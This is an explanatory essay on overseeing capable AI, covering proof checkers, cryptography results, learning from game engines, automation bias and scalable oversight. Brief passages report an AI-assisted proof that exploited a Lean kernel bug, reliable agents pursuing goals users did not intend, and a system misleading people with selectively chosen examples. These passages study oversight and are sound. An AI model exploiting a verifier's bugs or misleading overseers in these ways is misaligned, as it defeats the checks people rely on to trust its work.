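A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture holds that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a programming mistake in Lean's kernel. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug.

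Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence for their value. After the Collatz incident, an AI system from OpenAI found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But a second check, like a vote, helps only if the checkers don't share the error. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

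Lean's developers have since added more protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof that it will not accept contradictions, as long as standard set theory contains none. A second version in another programming language guards against errors in the software that runs the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, recalls that mathematicians used it to check the Riemann proof. He writes that he has never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The Collatz disproof shows that such an exploit is possible, but the developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected checkers.

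### What the lattice results meant for encryption

A machine-checked proof established an important result in late 2026 but left people unsure how worried to be. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model, with proofs checked in Lean. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the cryptography relies on problems about such grids that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The US standards agency NIST has based two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices with extra algebraic structure. One paper presents a faster quantum attack on some problems of this kind, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

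Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It concluded that the attack is far from breaking the standards and would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks.

The theorem is compatible with this conclusion because it describes how the number of operations in the attack grows. Leaving aside some smaller factors, that number is n^O(log n) for a fixed number of components, where n is the size of each structured component. The O stands for an unspecified constant multiple, so the attack could take n^(c·log n) operations for any constant c. The standards use n = 256, which gives 2^(64c) operations with logarithms to base 2. The formula is therefore consistent with both 2^64 operations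 (c = 1), which might be a practical threat, and 2^1024 (c = 16), which would be far beyond any conceivable computer.

The panel therefore had to estimate how many quantum operations the attack would actually need, and used AI models to help. Even for the smallest versions of the standards, the estimate was far above 2^1000. Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that this is much larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The panel also pointed out that the attack's advantage appears as n grows, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security.

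None of this follows from the theorem alone. The panel also needed to know how the standards work, what resources quantum computation requires and what the alternatives are. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the move. Some news coverage nevertheless described the result as cracking advanced encryption, according to Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

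Outsiders could at least examine these results. That week, US agencies warned about other AI discoveries, which affect encryption already in use. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that these discoveries came from unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the proofs or methods, the public has to rely on the agencies' judgment that there is no immediate and widespread threat.

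The future security of the lattice standards is also hard to certify. CIRG expects researchers to improve the new attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic reported that it had found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on those without the extra structure. The panel regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. But as with a report that a contract has no flaws, its value depends on how thorough the search was. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

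## Can people learn a machine's new ideas?

People can learn some of a machine's new ideas. Top chess players have picked up ideas that researchers extracted from AlphaZero, and professional Go players have made better moves since they began training with AI. Experts who have learned an idea can use it to check the machine's work. But teaching is slow, and an explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

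### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

Chess players usually learn from an engine by looking at its moves and working out the reasons for them. They tend to explain the moves with ideas they already have, so they can miss a new one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for new ideas in AlphaZero's internal activity.

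When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. One of the layers Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384. They represent a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, given by a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For example, if a layer produced only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in one position and (2, 3, 4) in another, a concept with the weights (0, 1, 0) would score 5 in the first position and 3 in the second.

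To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. The preferred line had to score at least as high at every step:

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a worse one. The inequality is reversed for something that a plan avoids. Many lists of weights can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which sets most weights to zero and leaves out irrelevant detail. They searched positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself, because ideas it learned late in training are more likely to be new to people.

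The researchers first tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

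The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in the network's activity on grandmasters' games, and then on AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The novelty test is indirect, since grandmasters may know an idea that they rarely get to play.

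### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, each of whom holds or has held a world championship title. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, so the players had to work them out from the examples.

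| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour drew the pawn forward and weakened Black's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. A grandmaster can check this line once they see it, so finding it was a matter of deeper search. Knowing when a similar plan will work in another position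 is closer to insight. The player who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 seems too small, because if scores change by whole puzzles, this pattern gives a standard error of at least 0.32 across the concepts. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

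A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Grandmasters might have improved just as much after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, because they would have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers made this comparison for the AI students but not for the people. They acknowledge this alternative explanation and call the study a proof of concept.

The study also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games. In a field without such results, people who had learned a machine's mistake would show the same improvement.

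### Better moves in professional Go

Go players have been trying to learn from AI since AlphaGo played move 37. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

The researchers measured the quality of each move by comparing it with KataGo's choice in the same position. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 49%, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game. The sooner this move came, the more novel the game.

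The quality of play changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before superhuman AI, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, controlling for the player and the move number. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so the gap shrank to about 0.10 points.

Players could have improved by memorising the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues therefore excluded the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found a similar rise in quality among the rest. Some of those remaining moves could still have been copied from another program. But quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, and 99% of games had diverged from all earlier sequences of play by move 21. Nobody could have memorised the best reply to so many new positions. Players also chose better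 replies when an opponent had just played a different move from the one KataGo would have chosen. They therefore seem to have learned something general.

### Did AI cause the improvement?

A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't show this by itself, because other things may have changed too. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that help. In one, the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until a strong free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. The timing suggests that practising with a program mattered more than watching AlphaGo win.

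The other study looked at Korean players who had no access to such programs while in the army. They did not improve significantly, but players with access did. This is better evidence that AI caused the improvement, although soldiers may also have had less time to practise. Neither study shows that the moves were better because they were new, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open.

Some changes in Go began before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly different parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Positions became more interdependent and more like those in engines' games, but the rise started around 2008. Human players also made more errors as fights accumulated, while engines' error rates stayed low. People have thus learned to enter more complex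 positions without learning to handle them as well as engines do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the burst of change in openings after AlphaGo was brief and modest by historical standards.

Another reason for caution is that the quality score is based on KataGo's evaluations. If players picked up a mistake that KataGo shares, such as its overconfidence about rings of stones, the score would count it as good play.

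### Passing an idea on without the machine

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 1,155 people. It had a control group, which the chess study lacked. Participants moved through a network of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid such losses.

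Fifteen groups started with eight people, and another 15 started with five people and three programs trained on 1,000 networks. In each of the four generations that followed, people saw the average scores of the previous generation's members and chose one to learn from. In the human-only groups, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy. In all 15 mixed groups, people learned it from the programs, and in nine of those groups people still used it in the last generation. About 30% to 50% of the later participants in mixed groups also described the strategy in writing, which means many of them had understood it.

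This experiment is close to a best case, because the strategy takes one sentence to explain and learners could tell from the scores whom to copy. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a program as their teacher. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated learners who chose teachers at random, adding machines no longer helped the best strategy survive. Without reliable results, people may not know which machine ideas are worth learning. Some ideas may also be too hard to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy but hasn't yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

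### Reading ideas out of medical models

Researchers have also begun to look for new knowledge inside medical models, and they can test what they find on patients who were not in the model's training data. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that process abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested whether these features predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years after the scan.

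At the first site, 397 features predicted at least one diagnosis, giving 4,463 links between a feature and a diagnosis. Of these links, 69.3% held up in a separate group of patients and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7% of the testable links held up. But only 26.8% of the original links remained after the researchers adjusted for related features and for factors such as age and smoking. For example, fluid in the abdomen predicted 68 diagnoses before this adjustment and 14 after. Liver disease can cause both the fluid and later illness, so the fluid often adds little to the prediction once doctors know about the liver disease.

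The feature with the most links, I87, comes from the CT scans. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 after the adjustment, but nobody knows what it represents. Patients who have had their gallbladder removed tend to score higher on it, but this doesn't seem to explain its predictions. Researchers can therefore confirm that a feature predicts illness before they understand it, but doctors can't learn to look for it on a scan until someone works out what it is.

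Sometimes the feature is easier to describe. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The company found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, which Alzheimer's researchers had not studied systematically. A simple formula using only fragment length had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate group. Because the group was so small, the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the signal could be anywhere from weak to excellent. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease.

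*From Observation to Insight* (2026) warns that all these methods interpret the model rather than the world, and that their record in science is mixed. For example, researchers had hoped that the internal links in models of cells would reveal which genes control which others, but *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that the links mostly reflected which genes are active together.

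### Do explanations inform or persuade?

The grandmasters in Schut's study had to learn from examples without verbal explanations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that newer game-playing models can explain their moves in English, which could make teaching much faster. These explanations would help with oversight only if people could also tell good ones from bad ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from an AI model. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. Twenty-five people saw each type of explanation, and each person judged eight answers.

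| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't clearly support this, because showing people the model's full reasoning produced an equally large gap between how often they accepted right answers and wrong ones. The full reasoning led people to accept more right answers, while arguments for and against also led them to accept fewer wrong ones. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of ten points could easily be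 due to chance.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. They were also most likely to call the one-sided argument helpful, although they accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it.

Other experiments suggest that explanations make people more willing to agree with advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They didn't help people reject incorrect advice, which participants did 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where people first chose the right answer and then received a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion came with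 a written explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer in 73.3% of these cases.

People do better when they can compare an explanation with something else. In a fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants spotted the AI's errors by noticing where the explanation didn't match the evidence. An explanation is more useful for oversight if it points to something people can check for themselves.

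### What experts can check after they learn

Teaching experts a machine's insight can let them check its work as they would check for consistency. Once they have learned the machine's better rule, they stop marking its best answers as mistakes, and they can redo a sample of its work to find slips. But they also adopt the rule's errors, so they still need to check outcomes to find out where the rule fails.

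Experts can learn only a few ideas this way. The grandmasters studied 13 concepts between them, and a system can produce new ideas much faster than people can study them. Some ideas may not fit human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested a grandmaster-level network for human ideas such as control of the centre. The tests detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones, which matter more for its strength. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that the tests miss.

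Learning from a machine also depends on the machine not misleading people. A system could mislead them with true examples, for instance by showing only the positions in which a queen sacrifice works. AlphaZero had no incentive to do this, and the researchers took its concepts directly from its internal activity. If a system might mislead them, people would need to study its internal activity in the same way, or test what they had learned on cases that the system hadn't chosen and whose outcomes they could find out independently.

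## What is left to oversee when a machine is only more consistent?

A consistent machine makes the same errors every time, so people still have to find them. Finding them gets harder as the machine improves, because reviewers pay less attention to work that is almost always right and may lose the skill to check it. Many AI systems aren't consistent yet, though, even where they are right more often than people.

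Suppose a system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and its errors are random. It beats the expert from the first section, who was right in 82% of cases. But if you ask it every question twice, its two answers will differ on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the questions.

### How steady are AI agents?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents, able to take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Some tasks came from GAIA, a test of research and reasoning, and others from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times.

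Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so random word choice can't explain all the variation. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how busy the servers are, also change what a model writes.

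The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. Many agents were sensitive to the rewording, although most handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out. Overall reliability improved only a little over two years of new models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. These are only two tests, one with just 26 usable tasks, so agents may be more reliable at other work.

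### Random and systematic failures

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into bias and variance, their term for noise. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were more erratic and about equally accurate.

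Making models larger reduced the random share of error on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where it stayed level or rose. This share can rise even when random error falls. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance, the random part, falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the random share rises from 25% to 50%.

Random errors are easier to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Likewise, a majority vote of three attempts would raise the accuracy of the 95% system to 99.3%. Agents often can't use this method because they can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file and try again. Where it works, it leaves only the errors the machine makes consistently.

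### One error, repeated everywhere

If 100,000 patients have a disease that doctors miss 5% of the time, and each doctor errs independently, the doctors will miss about 5,000 patients. A single AI system that also misses 5%, but always the same patients, will miss 5,000 too. A second doctor's review would catch all but about 250 of the patients missed the first time, while running the AI system again would catch none.

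| Number of readings | Missed by independent doctors | Missed by the same system each time | Missed by the system and then by independent doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Two | 250 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Three | about 13 | 5,000 | about 13 |

If every hospital uses the same system, a second opinion from another hospital's system is worthless. The missed patients may also share a trait, such as a rare type of tumour, so one group could bear all of the errors. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that an unsupervised system could make its mistakes "at a massive scale". Attackers can also exploit a consistent error repeatedly, as they could with KataGo's. But once someone finds the error, developers may be able to correct it everywhere at once.

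The table exaggerates the contrast, because some cases are hard for both people and machines. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Panels of three people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, but only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong.

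People were still better second readers than another AI model. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and the people's. Someone who always knew which of two answers to trust would have scored 74.9% choosing between the two models' answers, and between 78% and 79% choosing between one model's answers and the people's. A second system is therefore most useful if it differs from the first in more ways than which company made it.

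Auditors can also take advantage of a machine's consistency. Suppose a system always fails on patients with a certain implant, who make up one patient in 1,000. A random sample of 300 patients would probably include none of them, but an auditor who deliberately checks one will find the error. The auditor has to think of the implant first, so random checks are still necessary for errors that nobody anticipated. This approach also requires the machine to treat similar cases alike, and the results on reworded tasks suggest that many language models don't.

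### Watching a machine that is rarely wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. People may follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions from AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them much less accurate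 than they were without advice. The paper also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave people AI assistance. In one version, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the questions that Sonnet had got wrong by itself, however, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The assistance made people agree with the model more often, including when it was wrong, and so made them less useful as a check. (The researchers caution that they did not design these comparisons to prove cause and effect.)

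Not every study finds that doctors defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which an algorithm could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors don't seem to have simply copied the chatbot's conclusions. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had made a serious mistake.

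### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that inattention can be a rational response to a reliable machine. Suppose careful review always reveals any error and takes $1 worth of effort per case, and an employer pays reviewers a bonus for each correct result. Reviewers who approve everything unread still get the bonus whenever the machine is right, so careful review gains them, on average, only the bonus multiplied by the machine's error rate. For that gain to match the $1 of effort, the bonus has to be $10 if the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer also has to pay it for almost every case, because almost every result is correct.

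Random spot checks don't solve this, because a reviewer who approves everything will pass nearly all of them. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the machine's errors become rarer. For simple bonuses like the one above, the cost grows in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. For more complicated schemes, they prove only that it grows at least as fast as a function of the logarithm of that number, which can be much slower.

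According to a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might reasonably choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, or drop human review and accept occasional failures. Review is cheaper if the machine has predictable weaknesses, since people then know where to look. Many reviewers also care about more than money, and a doctor has strong reasons not to miss a cancer. But professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when a machine rarely fails, according to the summary.

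Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. An employer could replace the machine's answer with a wrong one in 5% of cases and pay $20 for each planted error that a reviewer corrects. A careful reviewer would then earn an average of $1 per case, however rare the machine's own errors were. Reviewers who want the bonus have to check every case, because they don't know which ones contain a planted error.

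This works only if planted errors look like real ones. An employer can plant errors by altering the machine's answers, which may produce unnatural mistakes, or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes look natural but include only the kinds someone has noticed. A reviewer could find all of them and still overlook a new kind of failure. The proof also assumes that reviewers calculate their own interests correctly, which tired people may not do.

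### Do doctors lose their skills?

Even attentive reviewers can't check a machine if they have forgotten how to do the work. The best-known evidence that this might happen comes from colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors find adenomas. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

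The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

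But other things changed besides the software. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The workload had grown mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. So the patients may also have differed in ways the study didn't record.

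The results with AI switched on also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Loss of skill could explain this drop only if it outweighed the help from the software. A change in the patients or the workload seems at least as likely, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

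| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small fall among experienced doctors could easily be chance. The apparent lasting gain among inexperienced doctors disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. Three of the inexperienced doctors had below-average detection rates before the AI period and performed few of the colonoscopies after it, which raised the group's final figure. As a group, the inexperienced doctors don't seem to have lost skill or learned from the software. The trial doesn't directly contradict the Polish study, because it used different software and ignored smaller polyps. The software also didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

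Budzyń and two colleagues later described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when AI fails. They recommended regular practice with the software switched off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Such practice would also preserve the skills people need to redo a sample of a machine's work.

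### Letting people decide only the uncertain cases

People can concentrate on cases where the machine's confidence is low instead of reviewing everything. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. People and an AI system each rated the sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The AI system searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched.

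The system was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote among them on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or less, people's votes were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the system's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

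Help from the AI system raised accuracy further only when people did not see the system's opinion. Showing them just the search results and quotations it had found brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had judged incorrectly. As people became better at the task, the benefit of showing evidence disappeared, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate.

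This method reveals less about a machine's mistakes as the machine becomes more consistent. Based on the reported percentages, the AI system made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences that people never judged because the system was confident about them. Its confidence measured how often it gave the same answer, so an error that it made every time would have received a confidence of 100%.

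The method also hasn't worked as well on other tasks. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and types of assistance. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between people and AI was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better of the two. Perfect choices between Sonnet and unassisted people would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. People and models knew enough different things to help each other, but the confidence scores weren't reliable enough to show which to trust. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that on GAIA, some of the newest agents had become worse at telling their successes from their failures.

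### When the rule itself is wrong

A perfectly consistent machine can still do harm if the rule it follows is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a reliable agent may still pursue goals that its user didn't intend. Hägele and colleagues expect this problem to become relatively more important if developers give models poorly chosen objectives. As models improve, their random errors and their departures from the training objective should shrink, leaving the gap between that objective and what people wanted.

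Human inconsistency sometimes softens a bad rule. A lender might have a rule against lending to anyone without a fixed address, although most such applicants would repay. If loan officers quietly make an exception for 5% of 10,000 such applicants, 500 people get loans, and their repayments give the lender evidence that the rule is too strict. A machine that applies the rule every time refuses all 10,000, and the lender never finds out how many would have repaid. An audit that checks only whether the machine followed the rule would find no errors.

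This isn't a good reason to prefer inconsistent people in general. Loan officers may make exceptions for applicants who resemble them, and two equally deserving people may get different answers from different officers. But some exceptions reflect real knowledge, as the experts' successful departures from their usual weights did in the lens model studies. A lender could still use that knowledge by letting officers overrule the machine if they record their reasons, then checking how those loans turned out.

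The lender could also approve a small random share of the applicants the rule would refuse. This would show how often they repay, without depending on which officers make exceptions. The lender would lose money whenever one defaulted, and random approval would be unacceptable where one wrong decision could kill someone. In those cases, people have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in places that already follow a different rule.

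## How can people oversee a machine whose ideas go beyond their own?

People can test whether a machine's answers are consistent with each other, train it on imperfect labels, have AI systems criticise each other, or use AI systems as judges. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Most of these methods make people's existing judgment more consistent or apply it to more cases. Debate and critique can supply judgment that people lack, but only if a dispute can be reduced to something people can check.

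### Coherence checks

A coherence check tests whether a system's answers are logically consistent, so people can use it without knowing the right answers. For example, if a system gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it has to give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 30% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

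Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried this on chess, forecasts and bail decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The chess engine Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the position can't change who is winning. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, a contradiction that a beginner can see.

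More search made Leela more coherent, but eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven. Random sampling found failures with differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, while a method designed to find them raised this to between 0.08% and 0.2%.

The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, did much worse as forecasters. The table gives the share of tests in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

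| What should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals such as the number of people who have climbed Everest never fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
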